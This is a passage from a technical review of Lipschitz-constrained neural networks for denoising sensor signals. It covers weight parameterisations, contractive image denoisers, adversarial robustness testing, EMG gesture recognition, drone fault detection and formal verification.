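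Training balances the penalty against the error, so the weights end up near the limit but not exactly at it. Take a layer with a single weight w, an error of (w − 2)² and a penalty of (β/2)(w² − 1)². With β = 1 the best weight is 1.26, and with β = 10 it is 1.045. Ten such layers in sequence amplify a perturbation about 10-fold in the first case and 1.5-fold in the second. A designer can still certify the network by computing the norms after training, but cannot choose the resulting bound in advance.

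A parameterisation enforces the limit exactly. Training adjusts a matrix θ of free numbers, and a fixed formula turns θ into a weight matrix W with a norm of at most 1. This holds for every θ, so an ordinary optimiser can't break the limit. The formula adds computation to every training step, but after training one can usually store W and discard θ, and the network then runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

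The third method changes the optimiser. W starts as an orthogonal matrix, and every update moves it along the set of orthogonal matrices (mathematicians call this set a manifold). If G is the gradient of the error with respect to W, the update is

W ← W exp(−γS), with S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)

where γ is the step size. S is antisymmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so W stays orthogonal.

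Brau and colleagues know of no such update that acts directly on the filters of a convolutional layer. They describe an image classifier, LipNeXt, that avoids the problem by mixing its channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifting the result by fixed steps, and then applying the transpose of the matrix. None of these operations changes a vector's length. In a sensor signal, shifting some channels by one reading would let the layer compare neighbouring readings without a learned filter.

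### What happens to the weaker directions

Let θ be the matrix

```
0 2
1 0
```

which turns (a, b) into (2b, a). It doubles the second signal and leaves the size of the first unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2.

The simplest parameterisation, spectral normalisation, divides θ by this norm. Others produce an orthogonal matrix from the difference A = θ − θᵀ, which is

```
 0 1
-1 0
```

The Cayley transform computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Because A is antisymmetric, the transpose of the result is also its inverse, so the result is orthogonal. The matrix exponential computes I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and since A² = −I here, the series adds up to a rotation by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. A third option is to use the orthogonal matrix closest to θ, which keeps θ's singular vectors and sets both singular values to 1.

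| Matrix | Result for (a, b) | Factor for b | Factor for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ itself | (2b, a) | 2 | 1 |
| θ divided by its norm | (b, a/2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cayley transform | (−b, a) | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | (0.54a + 0.84b, −0.84a + 0.54b) | 1 | 1 |
| Closest orthogonal matrix | (b, a) | 1 | 1 |

Spectral normalisation halves the first signal, even though θ does not amplify it. If ten successive layers halve the signal's component in the same direction, less than a thousandth of that component remains. The network then stays within its sensitivity limit but loses part of the signal.

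The Cayley transform and the exponential avoid this loss, but they use only the antisymmetric part of θ, so every symmetric θ gives the identity matrix. θ is therefore better thought of as a set of free parameters than as a matrix that the formula corrects.

Repeatedly replacing the normalised matrix W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) brings it close to the nearest orthogonal matrix within a few rounds. The factor for the first signal rises from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that each round is also a gradient step on the penalty alone, without the training error. The penalty therefore fails to make the matrix orthogonal in training only because reducing the error moves the weights away from orthogonality.

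Orthogonal layers became popular for classifiers, which need to keep different inputs far apart, but a denoiser has to shrink the noise in its input. If all its layers are square and orthogonal, and its activation function only sorts groups of numbers, as GroupSort does, the network preserves the length of any perturbation too small to change the order of those numbers, including small noise. To remove noise, the network needs an activation such as ReLU, a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, or singular values below 1.

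### A residual layer that cannot amplify

Many image denoisers estimate the noise and subtract it, and the layer-by-layer rule cannot prove that such a network is nonexpansive. A special form of subtraction solves this problem. The layer computes

F(x) = x − (2/||W||²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

with the spectral norm in the denominator. The same matrix W appears twice, once transposed, and the proof depends on this.

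Let d be the difference between two inputs and v the difference between the two ReLU outputs. As in the on/off-pattern bound, each entry of v is a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the same entry of Wd. It follows that

||v||² ≤ v·(Wd)

Write c for 2/||W||². The squared difference between the two outputs of the layer is

||d − cWᵀv||² = ||d||² − 2c v·(Wd) + c²||Wᵀv||²

The middle term is at most −2c||v||², and the last is at most c²||W||²||v||², which equals 2c||v||². Their sum is therefore at most zero, so the outputs are never further apart than the inputs.

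With one input x, two neurons with weights 1 and −1, and b = −1 for both, ||W||² is 2 and the layer computes

x − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

This function clips x at ±1 and is the denoiser that halved the error of the raw valve reading. The layer-by-layer rule would give a bound of 3 on its sensitivity. The same form also represents the absolute value exactly, as x + 2 ReLU(−x), with a proved sensitivity limit of 1. The limit from absolute weights was 2.

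Brau and colleagues list this layer as CPL. They also report a theorem that ReLU networks built from nonexpansive residual layers can approximate any nonexpansive function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs. Whether this holds for functions with several outputs is an open question. The theorem therefore covers a gyroscope denoiser that returns only the newest value for one axis, but not one that returns a whole window.

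The layer needs an accurate value of ||W||. If the power method stops early and returns a norm that is 1% too low, c is about 2% too high, and the layer can enlarge a perturbation by 4%. Thirty such layers could enlarge it more than threefold. Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector, approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early does not make c too high.

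### Denoisers that an algorithm applies many times

Much of the interest in nonexpansive denoisers comes from image restoration, where an algorithm may apply the same denoiser again and again. Suppose a camera records y = Ax + noise, where A blurs the image x. A classical method looks for the image that minimises

½||Ax − y||² + g(x)

where g is large for implausible images. Forward-backward splitting does this by repeating two steps:

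- z = x − αAᵀ(Ax − y), which brings the image closer to the measurement
- x = the image u that minimises ½||u − z||² + αg(u), which makes it more plausible

The operation in the second step is called a proximal operator, and it is a denoiser. It maps a noisy image z to the u that minimises ½||u − z||² + g(u), which is the most probable clean image if the noise has variance 1 and clean images have a probability density proportional to e^(−g). For g(u) = t|u|, the operator is soft thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by t, stopping at zero. If g is zero between −1 and 1 and infinite elsewhere, the operator clips numbers at ±1.

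When g is convex, the proximal operator D has a stronger property than nonexpansiveness. For any two inputs y and y′,

||D(y) − D(y′)||² ≤ (y − y′)·(D(y) − D(y′))

Such an operator is called firmly nonexpansive. Expanding the squares shows that the condition is the same as

||change in the estimate||² + ||change in the removed part||² ≤ ||change in the input||²

where the removed part is y − D(y). The denoiser divides every perturbation between what it passes on and what it removes. In one dimension, this means a slope between 0 and 1. The function D(y) = −y is nonexpansive but not firmly so, because it reverses every change.

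In plug-and-play methods, a trained denoiser replaces the proximal operator. If the denoiser amplifies errors in some direction by only 5%, they can grow by a factor of 130 over 100 rounds. The first step of each round, which fits the estimate to the measurement, may not counteract this growth, because it leaves errors unchanged in details that the blur has erased from the measurement.

With a nonexpansive denoiser, the errors cannot grow, but the algorithm may not converge. For example, if D(y) = −y and the first step leaves an image x unchanged, the algorithm alternates between x and −x forever. A firmly nonexpansive denoiser prevents this, and with a suitable step size α, the algorithm converges whenever there is an image that both steps together leave unchanged. With a contractive denoiser, the distance between any two runs shrinks by a fixed factor in every round, so all runs converge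 to the same image.

There is a simple way to build a firmly nonexpansive denoiser. If N is any nonexpansive network, then

D(y) = ½y + ½N(y)

is firmly nonexpansive, and every firmly nonexpansive function has this form. To remove a disturbance completely, N has to return its negative, which a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can't do.

### A contractive image denoiser

Shukla and Nair built their image denoiser from 30 layers that each resemble one round of forward-backward splitting. Each layer receives the current estimate x and the noisy image y, and does the following:

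- It computes the mixture (1 − α)x + αy, where α is a learned number between 0 and 1.
- It applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail, soft-thresholds the detail with learned thresholds, and transforms back.
- It applies a convolution whose norm is at most 1/((1 − α) + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

The mixture shrinks the difference between two estimates x, multiplying it by 1 − α. The wavelet step never enlarges it, because the transform preserves lengths and soft thresholding is nonexpansive. The convolution may enlarge it, but not quite enough to undo the shrinking, so the whole layer has a factor just below 1.

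The method computes the norm of a convolution one frequency at a time. At each frequency, the filters act as a small matrix that mixes the channels, and the norm is the largest singular value among all these matrices. If the image wraps around at its edges, this gives the exact norm without the power method.

All the networks in the comparison were trained on the same image collection. On a standard set of 68 colour photographs, they reached the following PSNR in decibels. Noise levels are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and the PSNR of the noisy images is calculated from the noise level.

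| Denoiser | Noise 15 | Noise 25 | Noise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 24.6 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| DnCNN, every layer divided by its norm | 24.84 | 22.54 | 19.76 |
| D-FBS, an earlier nonexpansive denoiser | 30.12 | 27.54 | 23.87 |
| Contractive design | 32.74 | 29.78 | 25.61 |
| DnCNN, unconstrained | 33.63 | 30.72 | 26.52 |
| Restormer, unconstrained | 33.85 | 30.90 | 26.65 |

The contractive design came within 0.9 decibels of DnCNN and 1.1 of Restormer, so its mean squared error was roughly a quarter higher. On greyscale pictures of buildings, DnCNN led by 1.8 to 2.4 decibels. Dividing every layer of DnCNN by its norm severely worsened its denoising. At the lowest noise level, its output was barely better than the noisy image. A likely reason is the repeated weakening of directions seen in the two-by-two example. Replacing ReLU with GroupSort hardly helped.

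The ranking changed when an algorithm used the denoisers repeatedly to double the resolution of blurred photographs. In one such test on the 68 photographs, the contractive design reached 25.61 decibels, DnCNN 25.36 and Restormer 24.51. In the examples Shukla and Nair plotted, every run with a constrained denoiser converged, while runs with unconstrained ones could diverge.

Shukla and Nair also searched for harmful perturbations by following the gradient of the error. As the perturbation grew, the outputs of DnCNN and Restormer changed much more than the contractive design's output, and the contractive design's error map was almost blank. They published curves and error maps but no numbers, so the amplification factors aren't available.

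The proof doesn't show that the trained denoiser is contractive, or even nonexpansive, as a function of the noisy image. It compares two estimates x for the same noisy image y, but a disturbance at the sensor changes y, which enters every layer. Suppose α is 0.5, ε is negligible, and the convolution doubles its input, as the limit allows. For a uniformly grey image, which has no fine detail, each layer computes x + y. Starting from x = y, thirty layers return 31y. Training would never produce these weights, because they ruin the picture, but the constraints permit them. The convergence guarantee has the same gap, because a restoration algorithm gives the denoiser a different noisy image in every round.

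Limiting the convolution's norm to 1 would close the gap. If x and y each change by at most d, the mixture changes by at most (1 − α)d + αd = d, and the later steps do not increase this bound. The tighter limit would presumably reduce quality somewhat, since the looser one gives the convolutions more freedom.

A second, smaller gap arises when the denoiser processes a large image in overlapping patches of 64 by 64 pixels. With patches 32 pixels apart, a pixel belongs to up to four of them. A disturbance in that pixel can affect the output of every patch containing it, so the whole procedure can enlarge the disturbance up to twofold even if the network itself doesn't enlarge disturbances.

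### Why attention has no global limit

Restormer is a transformer, so it relies on attention. An attention layer treats its input as a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight of token j in the average for token i is proportional to

exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are learned linear functions of the two tokens. The weights thus depend on the product of two parts of the input.

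Consider three tokens that are single numbers, a, R and −R, and let every learned weight be 1. When a is zero, all three have the same weight and the average is zero. A small increase in a shifts weight from −R to R, and the new value of the first token rises with slope

(2R² + 1)/3

This is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Because R is part of the input and can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

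The valve denoiser tanh(y/s²) is also an average with exponential weights, but the two values it averages are fixed, so its slope has a maximum. In attention, the values come from the input, and their variance can grow with the input.

A transformer denoiser has finite sensitivity to ordinary signals. If the readings stay within a known range, or a clipping step keeps them there, R has an upper limit and so does the slope. One then needs a local bound for this range, which in a deep network has to account for how large the tokens can become in every layer.

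Layer normalisation, which transformers usually include, is also hard to bound. It subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so its gain grows without limit as the token's entries become equal. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the gain finite. If the tokens were stretches of raw gyroscope readings from a machine at rest, layer normalisation would enlarge the remaining noise to a standard size.

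Some transformers use a modified form of attention whose sensitivity is bounded. Brau and colleagues describe a version that replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, but its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalisation with a step that only subtracts the mean. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. For a denoiser that needs a proven limit on sensitivity, convolutions are the safer choice at present.

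### Limits for whole sequences

A denoiser with a sliding window uses each sensor reading many times, so a sensitivity limit for one window doesn't guarantee the same limit for the whole stream. For example, a filter that adds the last 448 readings, each multiplied by 1/√448, is nonexpansive for each window, but it outputs a constant bias at about 21 times its original size.

What one wants is a limit on the whole output sequence. For any two input sequences and any number of time steps,

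sum of squared output changes ≤ L² × (sum of squared input changes)

The low-pass filter from the beginning shows how to prove this for a system with memory. With c = 0.25, its output is 0.8 × old output + 0.2 × new reading. If the old outputs of two runs differ by s and the new readings by d, the new outputs differ by s′ = 0.8s + 0.2d. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so

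s′² ≤ 0.8s² + 0.2d²

If both runs start from the same memory, the sum of the s² terms over time is at most the sum of the s′² terms. Summing the inequality over time therefore shows that the output changes have no more energy than the input changes, so the filter is nonexpansive for sequences of any length. Control engineers call a system dissipative when it satisfies an energy balance of this kind, in which the memory holds some energy and none is created.

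To find the sensitivity limit of a single trained layer of filters, one can add the squared gains of all filters at each frequency and take the square root of the largest sum. *Trainable signal encoders that are robust against noise* uses a penalty during training to keep its audio filters close to a noise-robust form, in which together they pass all frequencies with the same total strength. If they passed some frequency at a tenth of its strength, a decoder would have to multiply it by ten to restore it, which would also amplify any noise that had entered between the filters and the decoder.

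*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) parameterises the convolutional layers of a deep network so that each one is dissipative. It writes a one-dimensional convolution as a system whose memory holds the last few readings, so an energy balance like the one above is possible. The size of each layer's output may also be measured with its own weighting of directions. The same weighting is used for the next layer's input, so the intermediate sizes cancel and only the overall limit remains.

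Weighting directions differently makes the limit less conservative. The product bound was 4 for the layer diag(2, 1) followed by ReLU and the layer diag(1, 2). Suppose we instead measure a change (p, q) between the layers by p² + 4q². An input change (a, b) becomes at most (2a, b), whose size by this measure is 4a² + 4b². The last layer turns (p, q) into (p, 2q), whose ordinary squared length is p² + 4q². The squared length therefore grows by at most a factor of 4 across the network, so the limit is 2, which is the network's exact sensitivity.

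A network can therefore have a limit of 1 even if some of its layers amplify. Pauli and colleagues describe a network with two tanh neurons that approximates a cosine. Both of its weight matrices have norm √2, so a method that holds every layer to 1 excludes it, but their condition allows it with a limit of 1. When they divided each weight matrix by its norm, the fit became clearly worse.

LipKernel uses the Cayley transform to turn free parameters into filters that meet the condition. The trained network consists of ordinary convolutions, while several competing methods compute each convolution through Fourier transforms. On a notebook computer, LipKernel layers with random weights took from under 1 to about 100 milliseconds to process an image, and the Fourier-based layers took 100 to 1,000 times as long. Fourier-based layers also treat the signal as a loop, so they would join the newest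 reading in a window to the oldest. LipKernel's convolutions need only the current and past inputs.

Pauli and colleagues tested LipKernel on classifying handwritten digits, not on denoising. With amplification limited to 1, it classified 96.6% of digits correctly, against 99.0% for an unconstrained network and 94.6% for one with orthogonal layers. A search found an amplification of 0.95 in the LipKernel network and 222 in the unconstrained one, so the limit proved for LipKernel was almost exact.

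A convolutional network uses only a fixed number of recent readings, while a recurrent network keeps a memory that it updates at every step, so it can track a slowly wandering bias with few parameters. Limiting the factors in each update is not enough to limit a recurrent network's sensitivity, because errors can build up in the memory. For example, a memory that keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds the new reading has no factor above 1, but it amplifies a constant bias tenfold.

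Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced recurrent equilibrium networks, which have a built-in limit on sensitivity over the whole sequence. At each step, the neurons' values depend on the memory, the new reading and one another, so the network has to find an equilibrium, a set of values that satisfies all the neurons' equations at once. Pauli and colleagues explain that these networks also use a direct parameterisation, so ordinary training preserves the guarantee. The guarantee can be a Lipschitz limit or a more general energy balance.

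A limit for sequences normally assumes that both runs start from the same memory, which may not hold after a restart or a fault. For the low-pass filter, the same addition shows that an initial difference s₀ adds at most 4s₀² to the sum of squared output changes, however long the filter runs. The difference shrinks by a fifth at every step. A network needs a similar proof that the effect of its initial memory fades, because otherwise one wrong value in memory could distort the estimate long after the sensor has recovered.

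## How is a network's robustness to noisy signals tested, and what have the tests found?

Some networks have no useful proven limit on their sensitivity, so engineers also test networks by feeding them disturbed signals and measuring the output. The disturbance may be random noise, a sensor fault, or a disturbance chosen by searching for the worst case.

### Random noise, unfamiliar noise and faults

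The simplest test adds random noise of several strengths to clean recordings and measures the denoiser's error at each strength. It should include weak noise, because a denoiser can make readings less accurate when there is little noise to remove. The linear filter 0.8y suits the valve sensor when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation drops to 0.1, the filter's mean squared error is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the raw reading.

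Even a long series of successful random tests is weak evidence about rare failures. If 10,000 independent trials produce no failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a network that processes 1,000 gyroscope readings a second could still fail every three or four seconds on average.

A harder test uses a kind of noise that did not occur in training. Two kinds of noise can have the same power but differ greatly in how often they produce large errors. Suppose 95% of the errors come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the other 5% from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, as when a sensor occasionally loses contact. The overall standard deviation is about 2.4. About 1.6% of the errors are larger than 10 in magnitude, nearly 400 times the share in Gaussian noise of the same power.

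Recorded sensor faults are more realistic still, but faults like the one on the Qantas Airbus are so rare that few recordings exist. Researchers can instead add faults to good recordings. *Assessing the resilience of sEMG classifiers to sensor malfunction and signal saturation* clips signals and switches off single sensors to test networks and other classifiers that recognise hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. It does so because most earlier studies reported accuracy only on clean laboratory data. These faults are large perturbations, so a certificate for small ones doesn't cover them. If one of eight equally strong channels drops to zero, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is 35% of the whole signal's.

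A deliberate search for harmful input changes can find failures that random tests miss. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) summarises an earlier study of four kinds of network that predict the behaviour of physical systems. Changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the prediction error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The search succeeded in over 98% of attempts, while random changes of the same size almost never did. Standard anomaly detection missed every successful change to a single input.

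### How the search works

For a denoiser D and a reading y, the search is an optimisation problem:

maximise ||D(y + d) − D(y)|| over all d with ||d|| ≤ ε

This measures sensitivity. To measure harm, one maximises the error ||D(y + d) − x|| instead, which requires knowing the clean signal x.

The two versions can lead to opposite perturbations. Suppose the valve is open (+1), but noise has lowered the reading to −0.1, so the denoiser tanh(4y) returns −0.38. With ε = 0.5, the largest change in the estimate comes from raising the reading to 0.4, which moves the estimate up by 1.30 to 0.92, close to the correct value of 1. The largest error comes from lowering the reading to −0.6, which gives an estimate of −0.98.

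The usual method is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with a small random perturbation d.
2. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which a small change of d increases the objective fastest.
3. Take a step in that direction: d ← d + γg/||g||, where γ is the step size.
4. If d is now longer than ε, shorten it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 is a projection, like the one that keeps weights non-negative during training. If the limit applies to each reading separately, step 4 instead clips every entry of d to the range from −ε to ε.

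The random start is necessary when the objective is the change in the output. At d = 0 that change is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and gradient ascent cannot move from there.

For example, the matrix that maps (a, b) to (a+b, a+b) has a spectral norm of 2. When the search starts from d = (0.1, 0), with ε and the step size both 0.1, the amplification is 1.41 and rises to 1.85, 1.96 and 1.99 in the next three rounds. If the search starts in the direction (1, −1), which the matrix maps to zero, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Testers therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the largest amplification they find.

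With very long steps, the search on a matrix becomes the power method. On a nonlinear network, the search may stop at a local maximum, where every small change to d weakens the attack even though a much better perturbation exists elsewhere.

Attacks on classifiers maximise the classification error. The fast gradient sign method raises or lowers every input by ε in a single step, according to the sign of the gradient. The repeated version is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it uses gradient ascent to increase the error.

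In *Adversarial signal denoising with encoder-decoder networks*, Casas, Klimmek and colleagues (2021) use "adversarial" to describe a training method, not such attacks. A second network learns to distinguish the denoiser's internal representations of clean signals from those of noisy ones, while the denoiser learns to make the two alike. They report better denoising of heart and motion signals than earlier methods, but this result concerns accuracy under noise, not the worst case.

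### Between a lower and an upper limit

Every perturbation d in the search gives a ratio, the change in the output divided by the size of d. The Lipschitz constant L is at least as large as each of these ratios, so

largest ratio found ≤ L ≤ Lipschitz bound

For the unconstrained audio denoiser with CReLU, the lower and upper limits on sensitivity were roughly 4 and 335, so its real sensitivity remains very uncertain. For the digit classifier built with LipKernel, they were 0.95 and 1. When the gap is wide, the attack may be weak, the upper limit may be loose, or both. A stronger attack can raise the lower limit, and a method such as LipSDP can reduce the upper one.

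Unlike with sensitivity, testing a classifier's accuracy under attack gives an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more mistakes. A certificate gives a lower limit. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) reports both limits for networks that read handwritten digits, using PGD as the attack.

These digit classifiers had a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, which does not necessarily make them fragile. A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the highest, and training aimed for the correct class to lead by 100 or 300 points. If a perturbation of size ε can change each score by at most 1,000ε, it can shrink the lead by at most 2,000ε, so a lead of 100 survives every perturbation smaller than 0.05. Dividing all scores by 1,000 would reduce the constant to 1 without changing any of the classifier's answers.

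A low constant can therefore fail to make a classifier more robust if its leads shrink too. This may explain the disappointing robustness of Parseval networks, early image classifiers that limit the sensitivity of every layer. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) reports that Parseval networks withstood attacks only negligibly better than ordinary networks, and that the accuracy of both fell at much the same rate as the attacks grew stronger.

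A denoiser can't rescale its output in this way, because the output has to be in the same units as the clean signal. This makes its Lipschitz constant easier to interpret than a classifier's.

### When an attack fails

A failed attack doesn't lower the upper limit, because the attack may have failed only because its search started where the gradient is zero. The slope of the valve denoiser tanh(100y) at y = 1 is so small that standard double precision rounds it to zero, yet lowering the reading by 1.1 would change the estimate from +1 to −1. With ε = 1.1, about seven out of eight random starting points have a computed slope of zero, and a search can't move from any of them.

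Rounding the readings before they enter the network also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can include the rounding when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient. This gradient is often good enough because rounding changes the readings only slightly. If a step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes steps that are random or have no usable gradient as difficult for attackers to circumvent.

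Attacks can also be found without gradients. Roy and colleagues describe attacks that use differential evolution, which combines candidate perturbations to make new ones and keeps those that do more harm. In one of the four networks, the search mostly changed the inputs to which the output was most sensitive according to the gradient (a correlation of 0.99). In another, the correlation was −0.47, so the gradients would have poorly predicted which inputs the search changed.

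A common defence puts a denoiser in front of an existing network to remove perturbations before they reach it. Several such denoisers for image classifiers looked robust until researchers used attacks that took the denoiser into account. A small linear example shows how attacks that ignore the denoiser can mislead. A network computes 5a − 4b from two sensor readings that normally agree. The worst perturbation of length ε changes its output by 6.4ε. A denoiser added in front of the network then replaces both readings with their average.

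An attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser uses the same perturbation as before. The perturbation's two entries nearly cancel in the average, and the output changes by only 0.078ε, so the denoiser seems to weaken attacks 82-fold. An attacker who knows about the denoiser raises both readings equally and changes the output by 0.71ε, so the denoiser weakens the worst attack only ninefold.

A nonlinear denoiser can make the whole system easier to attack. For example, a controller that doubles its input has a sensitivity of 2, but putting the denoiser tanh(100y) in front of it raises the sensitivity at y = 0 to 200.

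In a fair test, the attack therefore targets the denoiser and everything after it as one network. A certificate for the combined network holds regardless of what the attacker knows.

### Recognising gestures from muscle signals

The two studies that apply networks with a limited Lipschitz constant to control-related sensors both use classifiers, which return a label rather than the cleaned signal a denoiser would return.

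*EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks* (Neacsu, Pesquet and Burileanu, 2024) describes a network that recognises hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles. People with physical impairments can use such signals to control assistive devices. An armband with eight sensors records the signals, and the method cuts the recording into 250-millisecond windows that overlap by half. For each window, it computes eight descriptive numbers per sensor, so the network receives 64 numbers. Projection keeps the network's weights non-negative and limits its sensitivity, as in the audio denoisers.

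Neacșu shows in her thesis that a tighter limit on the Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy. With seven gestures and the exact projection, the constant was 0.35 at 75% accuracy, 0.65 at 85% and 0.95 at 95%. With 53 gestures, it had to be higher, at 1.56 for 65% accuracy and 3.88 for 85%. The constant also depended on the form of the constraint. Under the loosest of the three forms she compared, a network with 95% accuracy on seven gestures had a constant of about 139,000.

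For the robustness tests, she chose a constrained network with a constant of 0.87 and an accuracy of 92.95%, so it misclassified about 7 windows in 100. The best conventionally trained network reached 99.78%, misclassifying about 1 in 450. A second conventional network, trained to 92.99%, was a fairer comparison because it had nearly the same accuracy as the constrained one.

Neacșu ran three tests:

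- In the first, five attacks used full knowledge of each network. They included the fast gradient sign method and PGD.
- In the second, she added random noise to the raw muscle signals. Most of it was weak, with occasional strong bursts, to imitate poor skin contact caused by hair or sweat.
- In the third, ten able-bodied volunteers made the gestures while wearing the armband.

She concludes that the constrained network was more robust in the first two tests and more reliable with the volunteers. The published summary of the thesis gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much better the constrained network performed.

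Neacșu reports that the constrained network outperformed conventional ones in the live volunteer trial, although conventional training did clearly better on recorded data. She attributes this to better generalisation, meaning that the network coped better with data unlike its training data. The trial is especially relevant to real use because new wearers place the armband differently and have different muscles, which changes the signals in ways that neither random noise nor an attack imitates. As with the audio denoisers, the constrained network also had non-negative weights, so the limit may not be the only cause of the improvement.

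The certificate applies to the 64 descriptive numbers, not to the muscle signals. With a constant of 0.87, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 × 0.87, or 1.23, times the size of a perturbation. A change in the 64 numbers with a length below about 0.4 therefore cannot overturn a lead of 0.5. If one of these numbers counted how often the signal crosses zero, a tiny disturbance of a weak signal could change it a lot. The noise test covers the computation of the 64 numbers because Neacșu added the noise to the signals first.

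### Detecting a stuck control surface

The second study concerns small drones with elevons, hinged surfaces at the rear of the wing that control both pitch and roll. If an elevon does not move to the commanded position, the autopilot must detect the fault quickly. Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Design of Stable Neural Networks for Fault Detection in Small UAVs*, trained networks to detect such faults in real time. A small disturbance in the input could make such a network raise a false alarm or miss a fault.

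They measured the networks' stability by the Lipschitz constant and used spectral normalisation to limit the weight matrices during design. They report that this made the network more stable while keeping performance high, and describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and stability.

Spectral normalisation harmed the image denoiser DnCNN much more than the fault detector. A fault detector has an easier task because it needs to preserve only the signal features that distinguish a working elevon from a faulty one, and can weaken the rest without changing the classification. A denoiser has to return the whole signal at its original strength. Good results with a normalised classifier are therefore weak evidence that a normalised denoiser would work well on the same sensor.

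### Denoising layers in front of other networks

Song and colleagues tested a denoiser in front of YOLOv5, a network that finds objects in images. The denoiser was a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They added Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, to 999 photographs of vehicles. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones.

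| Images | Overall score | 50% overlap required | 75% overlap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, then denoised | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The denoiser recovered only about 5% of the loss in the overall score. Under the strictest requirement, where a detection must overlap the true object by 75%, it made the result worse. Song and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removed fine detail that the detector needs to locate objects precisely. They trained it only on clean images, so it was not trained to remove noise. They also did not test the detector on clean images that had passed through the autoencoder, which would show how much the autoencoder itself harms detection.

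This was an easy test for the defence because the noise pattern was not fitted to the detector, let alone to the autoencoder. Song and colleagues note that they did not consider an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. They also note, more generally, that when a denoiser minimises the average pixel error, the small part of a perturbation that remains can grow in the later layers of the next network. One remedy is to train the denoiser to preserve that network's internal values as well.

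Roy and colleagues obtained much better results with a neural operator, a network that predicts how an entire physical field changes over time. Their network takes the initial state of a simple one-dimensional flow at 64 points and predicts its state one time unit later. The denoising layer compresses the 64 values to 32, expands them again, and mixes the result with the original values in a learned proportion.

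The attack added a smooth bump to the initial state, about 20 points wide and up to 0.3 high, or 30 to 60% of the state's typical peak. Differential evolution searched for the most harmful position and height. The search apparently ran on the complete network, so it took the denoising layer into account. Roy and colleagues also tried a method they call active learning, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and adds examples of the most harmful bumps to the training data. All versions used 600 simulations for training.

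| Training data | Denoising layer | Error without attack (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth states | no | 3.27 | 12.15 |
| Smooth states and random bumps | no | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Smooth states | yes | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Active learning | no | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Active learning | yes | 1.21 | 0.83 |

The denoising layer reduced the error under attack from 12.15% to 2.64% with no bumps in the training data. Active learning reduced it further, but the final test used the same kind of attack as the training, which favours active learning. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Roy and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not test PGD.

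They suggest that the layer filters out high-frequency perturbations, but over 99% of the bumps' energy, calculated from their width, lies at frequencies no higher than those in the clean states. A filter that separates signal from noise by frequency would let the bumps through.

Roy and colleagues' error measurement shows that the network also let the bumps through. They compare its prediction with the correct solution for the initial state with the bump included. This makes sense if the bump is real. If it comes from a faulty sensor, the flow itself has not changed, and the right prediction is the one for the state without the bump. A denoising layer that removed the largest bumps completely would give that prediction, and by a rough estimate its error in this test would be several tens of per cent. The network's error was only 2.64%, so it must have followed the bumps closely, and a faulty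 sensor would have made its prediction wrong.

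## What can formal verification prove about a network that reads noisy sensors?

An attack that finds no harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists. Formal verification covers every perturbation in a stated set by mathematical reasoning, so a successful result is a proof. For a denoiser D, the designer chooses a region R of sensor readings, a perturbation size e and the largest change h that the controller can tolerate. The property to prove is then

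||D(y + d) − D(y)|| ≤ h, for every y in R and every d with ||d|| ≤ e

A global Lipschitz bound L proves this whenever L × e is at most h, but it often fails to prove a true property. For the valve denoiser tanh(4y) and e = 0.05, the global bound guarantees only that the estimate moves by at most h = 0.2. If R contains only readings above 0.7, the estimate moves by less than 0.004.

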